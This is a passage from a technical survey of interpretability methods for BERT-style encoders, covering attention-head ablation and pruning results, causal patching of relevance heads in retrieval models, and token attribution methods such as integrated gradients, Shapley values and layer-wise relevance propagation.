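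Michel and colleagues zeroed heads in a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. They removed heads one at a time, and also reduced one layer at a time to its single best head, leaving the other eleven layers intact. The largest loss from reducing a layer was 0.96 points of accuracy, in layer 9, and no layer's loss was statistically significant at the 0.01 level. They then repeated the layer test, choosing each layer's best head on 5,000 training examples and measuring accuracy on the validation set. The result held, so it does not come from choosing heads on the same data used to measure accuracy.

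Reducing every layer to one head at the same time would remove 132 of the 144 heads, and BERT cannot work after that without further training. Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads by the gradient importance score and removed them in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest. On MNLI, they could remove about 40% before accuracy noticeably fell. The limit was about 50% on MRPC and on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On SST-2, which uses film reviews, it was up to 60%, so a classifier for such reviews might work without about 86 of its heads. Beyond these limits, performance dropped sharply.

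Ranking heads by gradient score gave a better removal order than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone. This is surprising because the score only estimates an effect that removal measures exactly. It probably happens because most single removals barely change accuracy, so a ranking based on those changes is mostly noise. The gradient score uses the loss, which can change even when every prediction stays the same.

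Michel and colleagues also repeated the single-head removals on texts from other genres. The effects on the two test sets correlated above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. A head's importance therefore depends on more than the choice of test set, though this comparison used only one fine-tuned model.

The percentage of heads that BERT can lose also depends on how large a drop in performance the researcher tolerates. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) allows heads to be removed as long as the model keeps at least 90% of its full performance. For a classifier with 92.88% accuracy on SST-2, that allows a noticeable drop, to 83.6%. Studies use different thresholds, so percentages from studies whose thresholds differ are not comparable.

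### Removing heads and training afterwards

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) chose heads in BERT-base at random rather than by importance score. They zeroed those heads, fine-tuned the model for ten passes over the data, and averaged the accuracy over three random choices.

| Heads removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
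|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69% | 91.22% | 91.66% | 92.88% |
| 50% | 83.02% | 90.90% | 90.04% | 92.00% |
| 70% | 80.40% | 89.83% | 86.85% | 90.86% |
| 90% | 75.08% | 87.44% | 81.80% | 87.11% |

Removing half the heads lowered accuracy by 0.87 points on average. Even with 90% removed, the model kept more than 90% of its original accuracy on QQP and SST-2, and slightly less than 90% on the other two tasks. So when a model is fine-tuned after heads are removed, a good result with few heads is weak evidence that the remaining heads were the right ones to keep.

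The evidence for the "weak link" in the title comes largely from translation models. Earlier work had found that heads in certain layers matter more than others, so Budhraja and colleagues compared removing mostly those heads with removing mostly the rest. With 75% of heads removed, translation quality fell by 0.74 BLEU points when they removed mostly the supposedly important heads and by 0.61 when they removed mostly the others. At lower percentages, neither choice was consistently better.

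Removing all the heads in some of BERT's layers again showed no clear difference between the top and bottom of the network. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing the heads from middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of layers split between the two ends. For example, accuracy on SST-2 was 87.84% without the heads of the middle six layers and 92.31% without those of the top three and bottom three.

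In these experiments, a head's "importance" refers to the part of the network it belongs to. Budhraja and colleagues did not measure each BERT head's effect and then compare removing the strongest heads with removing the weakest. Their results are a good reason not to judge a head by its layer, but they don't show that a head with a large measured effect is as easy to replace as any other.

Removing a head without further training measures something different from removing it and then training the model. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes a head's importance when all the other heads are held fixed from its importance when they can adapt. Suppose that zeroing one head in the film-review classifier lowers accuracy from 93% to 80%, and that further training brings it back to 93%. The drop shows that the original classifier depended on the head, and the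 recovery shows only that the task can be learned without it.

Training also makes the surviving heads harder to interpret. The same paper points out that if these heads change a lot, they no longer match the original heads one to one. Voita and colleagues may therefore have found functions in the surviving heads of their translation encoder that those heads did not have before.

Budhraja and colleagues looked for heads that compensated for the removed ones by measuring how much the attention weights changed during fine-tuning on MNLI, but found no such group. When they removed whole layers, the average change in any two layers differed by less than 10%. This can be consistent with the finding that attention patterns change most in the last two layers. If every layer's weights change by a similar amount, the changes accumulate from layer to layer, and the top layers receive the most altered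 input.

The timing of the removal matters too. Budhraja and colleagues removed heads before fine-tuning, so they tested whether fine-tuning needs those heads to reach a good result. They used the ordinary fine-tuned model, with all its heads, only as a baseline. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) masked heads while fine-tuning BART-large, which has both an encoder and a decoder. It first averaged the heads' importance scores over several runs, because the scores varied with the seed and the learning rate.

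### A retrieval encoder and its four heads

For a search encoder, the number to explain is a document's score, which here is the dot product of the document and query vectors. Removing or replacing a head changes this score and may move the document up or down the ranking.

*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) examines which attention heads in TAS-B register how often a query word occurs in a document. TAS-B is a search encoder that encodes queries and documents separately. It is built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and has six layers of twelve heads each.

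For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two versions of a document, one with "snowfall" added at the end and one with the filler word "a". The lengths match, so the first version should score higher only because it contains the query word once more. They then ran the model on the filler version, replaced one head's output with its output on the "snowfall" version, and measured

$$\text{impact} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{added}} - s_{\text{filler}}}$$

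where each $s$ is the document's score. If the filler version scores 100, the version with the added word scores 104 and the patched run scores 103, the impact is 0.75. An impact of 1 means that this one head restores the whole difference. Chen and colleagues made such pairs from the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 queries and kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most.

Heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out (layer.head, both counted from zero). Their effect was large for the top 10% of documents for each query and almost absent for the bottom 10%, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mainly to other occurrences of the same word. The other two heads do not match duplicates, and they suspect that these heads combine the earlier heads' outputs.

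They also ablated the four heads, once with zeros and once with each head's average over the documents for a query, and performance fell clearly both times. This was useful because patching alone does not test whether the model needs the heads.

Two reproductions appeared in 2025. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) used the original study's dataset and extended the method to other languages and to document length. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (Van Marken and Petcu, 2025) found that the original code did not put the filler word where the original paper said it did, and corrected the placement.

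| Test | Study | Heads that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Word added at the end | Chen and colleagues | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 |
| Same test, dataset from the original study | Savolainen and colleagues | The same four |
| Same test, filler word corrected | Van Marken and Petcu | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 |
| Word added at the start | Savolainen and colleagues | No strong effects; three of the four heads had the lowest values |
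| Word added at the start | Van Marken and Petcu | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, with a negative effect |
| Spanish and Chinese | Savolainen and colleagues | None |
| Document length | Savolainen and colleagues | None comparable |

Three of the four heads remained after the coding error was corrected, so the error does not fully explain the original result. The label "term-frequency heads" looks doubtful, though. A head that simply tracked how often a word occurs should have a similar effect wherever the extra word is placed, but the effect of these heads varied with its position.

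When Savolainen and colleagues patched all the information at a token position, the effect was much the same in Spanish and Chinese as in English. It started at the added word and moved to the classification token in the last layers. No individual heads stood out in Spanish or Chinese, however, and the researchers suggest that English pre-training may be why.

The impact formula can also hide whether an added word raised or lowered the score. Suppose that adding the word lowers the score from 100 to 99, and that patching a head gives 99.5. The impact is 0.5, the same as if the word had raised the score and the head had accounted for half of the increase. Van Marken and Petcu found that an extra occurrence lowered the score in about 8% of pairs when the word had already been added once, and in 39% when it had been added ten times. They dropped those pairs from their analysis of repeated words.

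A small denominator is also a problem, because it turns a tiny change into a large impact. For this reason, van Marken and Petcu left out another original test, which replaces every occurrence of a query word with the filler. Only about 10% of the documents contained the chosen word, so the two versions were identical in most pairs.

### Rerankers

A reranker, or cross-encoder, takes the query and a document together as one input and outputs a relevance score. Search systems use it to reorder a short list of candidates. Its heads can attend directly from a query word to the document, which TAS-B's heads cannot do.

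*Pathway to Relevance* (2025) studied a fine-tuned encoder with path patching, a version of activation patching that isolates one component's effect on another by keeping the network's other later values at their originals. Working backwards from the output, it first looked for heads that directly affect the relevance score, then for heads that feed into those. It found that matching heads compare query words with the document, other heads build a representation of the query in context, and relevance-scoring heads combine the results.

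The paper describes this as a semantic version of BM25, a standard formula from before neural search. BM25 scores a document by how often each query word occurs in it, giving rare words more weight. Tracing the connections explains more than a list of important heads because it also shows what each group passes on. It doesn't show whether the matching heads developed when the model learned to rank or already matched words in the base checkpoint. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) examines more broadly how such rerankers judge relevance.

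Results like these may not carry over to ModernBERT, because some of its layers limit attention to a short window. A head in those layers cannot connect a query at the start of the input with a matching word several hundred tokens later, so any direct match over that distance has to happen in the other layers.

### Why the base checkpoint matters

If removing a head lowers the film-review classifier's accuracy by four points, the drop alone doesn't show what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning may have changed that head, or it may have changed later layers to make more use of the head's output. It may also have changed neither, if the new classifier layer is using information that was already there.

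*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scored BERT's heads by their contribution to the final prediction and found that the scores correlated strongly between datasets with similar tasks. It concluded that fine-tuning for similar tasks adjusts the same subset of heads. But all the models started from the same pre-trained weights, and heads that fine-tuning left unchanged would produce the same correlation.

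A decoder study, Lin's (2024) *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, has a similar gap. Lin trained GPT-2 to choose "left" or "right" from a description of moving coloured dots, then zeroed every head in a fine-tuned model and in one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned model depended mostly on heads in later layers, and the model trained from scratch depended mostly on heads in the first layer. Lin concluded that the later heads had largely developed during pre-training, because their attention patterns did not look specific to the task.

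Lin's comparison shows that pre-training leads to a different solution, but it doesn't show that the important heads stayed the same during fine-tuning, because a head can keep its attention pattern and still change the information it passes on. Lin could have tested this directly by putting the base checkpoint's weights for those heads back into the fine-tuned model. If accuracy had held, that would have shown that the changes to those heads were not necessary for the task.

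Michel and colleagues repeated their removals during training, on a small translation model that started from random weights. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all the heads mattered about equally. From epoch 10 on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score. The early checkpoints justify saying that the difference between important and unimportant heads grew during training, because a test of the final model alone would have shown the difference but not when it arose.

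Doing the same with BERT is harder, because the base checkpoint has almost no accuracy to lose. A researcher could freeze the base encoder, train only a classifier layer on top of it, and remove the same heads from both models. Search encoders avoid this problem, since the base checkpoint already produces vectors that can be scored. However, the extra query word may barely change the base checkpoint's score or may lower it, which makes the impact ratio useless. For that comparison, the change in score itself is a better measure, reported along with how widely each checkpoint's scores normally vary.

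## How scores are assigned to tokens

Head ablation can show that a film-review classifier depends on a particular head, but not which words of a review most affected its output. Token attribution takes one text and one output number and gives each token a score, so "superb" might get 2.1 and "thin" −1.3. The scores depend on the model and on the researcher's choice of method, output number and baseline input.

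### Choosing the output number

Suppose that in a simple classifier, the word "but" adds 1 to both logits, while "superb" adds 3 to the "positive" logit and subtracts 1 from the "negative" one.

| Output number | Score of "but" | Score of "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" logit | 1 | 3 |
| "Negative" logit | 1 | −1 |
| "Positive" minus "negative" | 0 | 4 |

All three rows are correct, but the first row makes "but" look like evidence for a positive prediction, even though the word favours neither class. With two classes, the difference between the logits is usually the best number to explain because it alone determines the prediction.

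Probabilities and losses cause a different problem. Write $d$ for the logit difference, $p$ for the probability of "positive" and $\mathcal{L} = -\log p$ for the loss on a positive review. Their gradients with respect to any input number $x_i$ are

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_i}$$

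Within one text, the gradients of $d$, the probability $p$ and the loss rank the inputs in the same order of size, though the loss reverses the signs. Between checkpoints, the three can change by very different amounts. Suppose longer fine-tuning raises $d$ from 2 to 4 on some review but leaves the gradients of $d$ unchanged. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.105 to 0.018, so every gradient score for the probability shrinks to about a sixth of its size, although the model has only become more confident.

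Token scores also depend on which class is being explained. *Self-Attention Attribution* explains the probability of the correct label, but a researcher could also explain whichever class the model predicts. If two checkpoints disagree about a review and each one's own prediction is explained, a word that pushes both toward the same class will get opposite signs. Choosing one class in advance for both checkpoints avoids this.

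### Gradient times input

A linear model needs no special method. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, then feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value. In a deep network, the gradient can take the place of the weight:

$$s_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The method takes gradients with respect to the embedding vectors that enter the network, because words are discrete and can't be varied continuously. Each token therefore gets 768 scores, one for each number in its vector. The gradient importance score for heads has the same form, with a head's output in place of the embedding.

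The sum of these scores is a straight-line estimate of $f(x) - f(0)$. It uses the slope at the text itself and assumes that this slope holds all the way down to zero, which is a long way in a network that bends and flattens. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example of what can go wrong:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives a score of 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The cap on the output hides the contribution of $x$, as it did in the earlier example of two heads that do the same job.

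### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to collect the gradient along the whole way from a baseline input $x'$ to the text $x$. The points on the straight line between them are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

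Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output on the left and a sum with one term per feature on the right. That term is the feature's integrated gradient:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

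The derivation also proves the property that researchers call completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the logit difference is 5 for the review and 0.5 for the baseline input, the scores add up to 4.5. A score of 1.5 for "superb" is then a third of the total, which is more precise than shading on a heat map.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. With 20 points, the example gives 0.9 instead of 1 (taking the slope at the corner as 0), and with 300 points it gives 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend adding up the scores and comparing the total with $f(x) - f(x')$. This check takes almost no extra computation, and a study that uses the method should report its result.

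Completeness alone is a weak guarantee, since a method that gave the entire 4.5 to the full stop would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also require, among other things, that an input the function ignores scores zero and that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always meets the second of these requirements. This is a good argument for the straight line, but it doesn't settle whether to use a path at all. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

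Linearity may be the most useful of these requirements for studying fine-tuning. If a function is a weighted sum of other functions, its integrated gradients are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote. If models trained with five different seeds share a baseline input, the average of their scores is exactly the score for their average logit. Likewise, the scores for the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits are the scores for the first minus the scores for the second. Neither shortcut works for a probability computed from those logits.

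### The baseline input

An integrated gradient always compares the text with a baseline. In the example above, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. Each score is correct because it is the exact change in output from its baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For a two-class model, this advice fits the logit difference, which is zero when the model is undecided. A class probability near zero would instead mean that the model confidently predicts the other class.

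For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline with a zero vector for each token. This matches no real input, but the paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limit of unimportance. Another option is padding tokens, which normally fill up short texts in a batch. BERT hides them from every other position during training, so a text of visible padding is also unlike the inputs it was trained on. Mask tokens are closer to those inputs, because BERT's pre-training uses them to mark words for prediction. But a mask still indicates that a word belongs there, and a text made up only of masks is unusual.

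Starting the path from a zero vector can give misleading scores in BERT. Before the first layer, BERT adds the word, position and sentence vectors and normalises the sum, which cancels any common scaling. If the path starts from zero for the whole sum, the summed vector gives the first layer practically the same input at half its size as at full size. The output therefore stays almost constant along the path and changes abruptly right next to zero, where a sum over 20 or 300 points will miss the change. The scores then add up to nearly zero, which the completeness check would reveal. Zeroing only the word vector, and leaving the position and sentence vectors in place, avoids the problem.

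The researcher also has to decide how to treat the classification token and the separator. Sundararajan and colleagues left the start and end markers unchanged in their translation baseline. Markers that are the same in the text and the baseline always score zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. If the baseline replaces them, they receive a share of the total score, which changes how much is left for the words.

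The scores can also be computed against many baselines. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), they then add up to the output for the text minus the average output for the baselines. If the baselines were other film reviews, the scores would describe what sets this review apart from a typical one. Choosing a baseline resembles choosing between zero, mean and resample ablation for heads.

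Fine-tuning can change the output for the baseline as well as for the text. If a review's logit difference is 5 at both checkpoints but the baseline's rises from 0 to 2, the total of the token scores falls from 5 to 3. At least some scores must therefore change, even though the model's prediction for the review and its margin stay the same.

### From 768 numbers to one score per word

768 scores per token are too many to read. Adding them with their signs gives one score and preserves completeness. The alternative is to take their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never negative.

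The signed sum and the norm can rank tokens differently. Suppose one token's vector has scores of 3 and −3 and another's has 1 and 1. The signed sums are 0 and 2, but the norms are 4.2 and 1.4. The signed sum is better for explaining a verdict, because effects that cancel in the sum also cancel in the output. The norm also cannot distinguish "superb" from "thin", since it shows how much a word matters but not in which direction.

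When the tokenizer splits a word, the scores of its pieces have to be combined, either by summing or by averaging. Suppose "unwatchable" is split into three pieces that score −0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, while "dull" stays whole and scores −1.0. Summing gives "unwatchable" −1.8, which is more negative than "dull", but averaging gives it −0.6, which is less negative. Only the sum preserves completeness, but it lets words with many pieces accumulate larger scores. Two checkpoints of the same encoder share a tokenizer, so either rule treats them alike. BERT and ModernBERT have different vocabularies, and averaging could make them look different for that reason alone.

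### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion scores a token by removing it, running the model again and measuring the drop in the output. This is head ablation applied to the input, and it needs no gradients. The example review has ten word and punctuation tokens, so scoring them takes ten extra runs.

A researcher can remove a token by deleting it or by replacing it with a mask, and the results may differ. Deleting "thin" from "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" leaves an ungrammatical sentence and moves every later token one position to the left. A mask keeps the positions, but BERT learned in pre-training to predict masked tokens from context, and "but" is a strong clue that the missing word is negative.

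Occlusion also has the weakness of single-head ablation. If a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", removing either word may have no effect because the other is enough. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, a method for shortening prompts, write this as an interaction. With $h(D)$ for the harm from deleting the set of tokens $D$,

$$\Delta_{ij} = h(\{i,j\}) - h(\{i\}) - h(\{j\})$$

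If each deletion alone costs 0 and the two together cost 1, the interaction is 1. Suppose that no interaction exceeds $\gamma$, whatever else is missing, and that deleting any single token $i$ costs at most $C s_i$, a constant times its score. Deleting $q$ tokens then costs at most

$$C\sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,q(q-1)$$

The second term grows with the number of token pairs, from 1 for two tokens to 45 for ten. Low individual scores for ten tokens are therefore weak evidence that a model could do without all ten if they were removed together. The first term relies on the assumption about the scores, which the proof does not establish.

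Shapley values deal with shared roles by averaging. Start from a text with every token removed and put the tokens back one at a time, in some order. Each token gets the change in output at the moment of its return, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present and $n$ for the number of tokens,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

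For any one order, the changes add up to the total change, so the averages also satisfy completeness. The ten tokens in the example review have 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 subsets, so a researcher can calculate the scores exactly. Thirty tokens have over a billion subsets, so a researcher has to estimate the scores by sampling.

Three small functions show how far the methods can differ. The baseline is zero in each case, and the output is 1.

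| Function and inputs | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ at $a=1$, $b=1$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| $a \times b$ at $a=1$, $b=1$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| $\min(a, b)$ at $a=1$, $b=3$ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

When either input is enough, as in $\min(1, a+b)$, occlusion and the plain gradient can give neither input any credit. When both are needed, as in $a \times b$, they count the same output twice. Sundararajan and colleagues use $\min(a, b)$ to compare their method, integrated gradients, with Shapley values. If $a$ is smaller all along the path, integrated gradients give it all the credit, because only the smaller input limits the output. Shapley values split the credit because neither input raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer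 somewhat subjective. Both answers describe the function correctly, so two methods can score the same review differently without either being wrong.

They also worry that Shapley values depend on combinations unlike anything in training, such as a review reduced to "plot but superb". That objection is fair, but it also applies to their own method, which uses vectors that don't correspond to any word, such as one halfway between a baseline and "superb".

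A related method that takes less computation than Shapley values removes random sets of tokens and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each token. Each token's coefficient is its score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes this as a standard approach, and Kim and colleagues applied the same design to attention heads. The method's drawback is that it needs a new set of removals for every new text.

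### Passing relevance through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output number and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the tokens. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, give the rule as

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} q_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ and $q_{jk}$ is what unit $j$ contributes to it, usually its activation times the connecting weight. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9 and a relevance of 1, the shares are 30 and −29.

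LRP's plain rule fails to preserve the total in attention and layer normalisation, because these operations multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input. Vasileiou and Eberle treat the attention weights and the normalisation denominator as fixed numbers, which restores the total except for what the network's constant terms contribute. But a word then gets no credit for changing where a head attends. If "but" matters only because it directs a later head to "superb", LRP with these rules will miss its effect, as will ablation with fixed attention patterns.

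LRP scores also depend on how a network carries out a calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that, for inputs that are not negative, amount to

$$\max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

The two networks always give equal outputs for the same inputs. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, LRP gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because gradients depend only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based methods, among those that also pass this test.

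Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a defect that LRP scores depend on how a network calculates its output. It may not be a defect in a study of fine-tuning, which looks partly for changes in that calculation. However, LRP scores can change even when the output still depends on the words in the same way. Integrated gradients can also differ between seeds, because two fine-tuned encoders can agree on every real review and still respond differently to the in-between vectors on the path.

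Some methods designed for encoders work forwards instead. GlobEnc (2022), by Modarressi and colleagues, measures the length of the vector that each position contributes to each other position in a layer, then multiplies the resulting tables together across layers. For example, if the classification token takes 70% of its content from "acting" in one layer, and "acting" takes 40% of its content from "superb" in the layer before, then 28% of the classification token's content comes from "superb" by that route. Lengths have no sign, so the result shows how much a word contributes but not which class it supports.

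DecompX (2023), by the same group, keeps the vectors themselves. It writes every position's vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts through the network separately, including the feed-forward layers:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

The vector at each position is split into parts, one for each input token. Before the first layer, each vector comes entirely from its own token. With the attention weights held fixed, attention only mixes the parts in known proportions, but splitting the output of the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward layers requires an approximation. After the last layer, multiplying each part of the classification token's vector by the classifier layer's weights gives the corresponding input token's signed contribution to a logit.

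Raiyan and colleagues used GlobEnc and DecompX on a BERT model to choose which tokens of a prompt to keep, then gave the shortened prompt to a much larger decoder. This method can work well if the scores pick out informative words, even if they don't accurately describe BERT's computation, so good results with the decoder are not evidence that the scores are faithful to BERT.

### Linking tokens to heads

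*Self-Attention Attribution* applies the integral to attention weights instead of embeddings. Let $A_h$ be the attention pattern of head $h$ in one layer, $A$ all twelve patterns of that layer, and $F$ the model's output as a function of them. The scores for head $h$ are

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Each entry belongs to one head and one pair of positions, so the twelve-token review gets 1,728 scores per layer. A sum over 20 points was accurate enough in practice, and a text of 128 tokens took about one second on a V100 graphics card.

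At $\alpha = 0$ all attention weights are zero, so every head in the layer outputs zero. By completeness, the layer's scores add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, the effect of zero-ablating all twelve heads at once. The method therefore divides this effect among heads and pairs of tokens. It has the drawbacks of zero ablation, and it also relies on attention weights that never occur in a working model, such as weights that sum to 0.3 instead of 1. Each layer has a separate total, so adding scores across layers would count the same effect repeatedly.

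The scores can differ greatly from the attention pattern. For a pair of sentences that a fine-tuned BERT classified as contradictory, one head attended heavily to the separator, but the connections to the separator scored close to zero. The connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other scored highest.

To score a whole head, *Self-Attention Attribution* takes the largest entry in each text and averages it over texts:

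$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(\text{Attr}_h(A))\big]$$

Scoring each head by its maximum attribution entry ranked heads for removal about as well as the gradient importance score did. The maximum ranks a head with one strong connection above a head with many moderate ones, even if the second contributes more in total. It also ignores negative entries unless all of them are negative. Summing the entries would fit completeness better.

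The links are between positions, and the vector at a position can contain information from several words. By layer 9, the vector at "acting" also contains information from "superb" and everything else it has attended to, so a high score for "acting" in that layer may be due to any of these words.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues link tokens to heads with a regression. Raw attention weights are unreliable as explanations, but some heads attend to the tokens that matter more consistently than others do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn one coefficient per head, $\theta_{\ell h}$, from the effects of random removals on a set of training texts. They then score token $i$ in a new text as

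$$s_i = \sum_{\ell,\,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the token. New texts need no removals, which makes the method cheap to use. The coefficients are not measures of the heads' own effects, though. A head may attend to exactly the right words and write nothing that the model uses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked with decoders, and an encoder version would have to choose which position's attention to read, most naturally that of the classification token.

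### Scores for pairs of tokens

In an embedding model, the number to explain is the similarity of two texts. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) say in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that ordinary attribution is not enough, because the similarity is computed by multiplying two vectors and so depends on how features of the two texts combine. A table with one score for each pair of tokens can show, for example, that "superb" in one review matches "excellent" in another.

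Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derive such a table from integrated gradients. Let $e(a)$ and $e(b)$ be the vectors of two texts $a$ and $b$, and let the similarity be their dot product. Each of the numbers in $e(a)$ is an ordinary function of the text, so completeness holds for it separately. For number $k$, with reference text $r_a$ as the baseline input,

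$$e_k(a) - e_k(r_a) = \sum_i (J_a)_{ki}\,(a - r_a)_i, \qquad (J_a)_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k\big(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The table $J_a$ is the integrated Jacobian, which holds the average gradient of every output number with respect to every input number. Multiplying this equation by the same one for $b$ and adding over $k$ gives

$$\big(e(a) - e(r_a)\big)^\top \big(e(b) - e(r_b)\big) = \sum_{i,j} (a - r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^\top J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b - r_b)_j$$

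Each term on the right is the score of one pair of input numbers. A twelve-token text has 9,216 input numbers, so two such texts have about 85 million pairs. Adding up the 768 × 768 scores for each pair of tokens reduces them to a 12 × 12 table.

The left side equals the similarity only if the reference texts have zero vectors. Multiplied out, it is

$$e(a)^\top e(b) - e(a)^\top e(r_b) - e(r_a)^\top e(b) + e(r_a)^\top e(r_b)$$

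Suppose $e(a) = (3, 1)$, $e(b) = (2, 2)$ and both reference vectors are $(1, 1)$. The similarity is 8, but the scores add up to $8 - 4 - 4 + 2 = 2$. If both reference vectors are zero instead, the last three terms are zero and the scores add up to 8.

No ordinary text has a zero vector, so Möller and colleagues assign one to a sequence of padding tokens as long as the text, by subtracting that sequence's vector from the encoder's output. They also replace cosine similarity with the dot product, because cosine is undefined for a zero vector. Both changes alter the similarities, so the researchers fine-tune the model again. On a standard similarity benchmark, the rank correlation with human ratings (times 100) was 85.9 for their best adjusted model and 87.6 for the same model without the adjustment. For a model built on plain RoBERTa, it was 77.7 with the adjustment and 86.1 without.

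For a study of fine-tuning, the extra training is a bigger problem than the loss of accuracy, because the exact scores describe the adjusted model, and the original may not have used the same words. The trainable gates of Voita and colleagues had the same flaw.

Möller and colleagues published an approximate version in 2024 that works on unmodified models, and Opitz and colleagues report that its scores correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies it to CLIP, which compares texts with pictures. The approximation ignores the three terms that contain a reference vector. These terms are easy to compute for a dot-product model, and a comparison between checkpoints should report them because fine-tuning may change them a great deal, especially if the base checkpoint gives all texts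 rather similar vectors.

A researcher who only wants to know which words of $a$ matter can skip the full pair table if the reference vector is zero. Each row of the table then sums exactly to the ordinary integrated gradient of $e(x)^\top e(b)$ at $x = a$, with the vector of $b$ held fixed. Computing this gradient directly takes one backward pass per point on the path. The full table takes one pass per point for each number in each of the two vectors, or 1,536 passes per point for vectors of 768 numbers.

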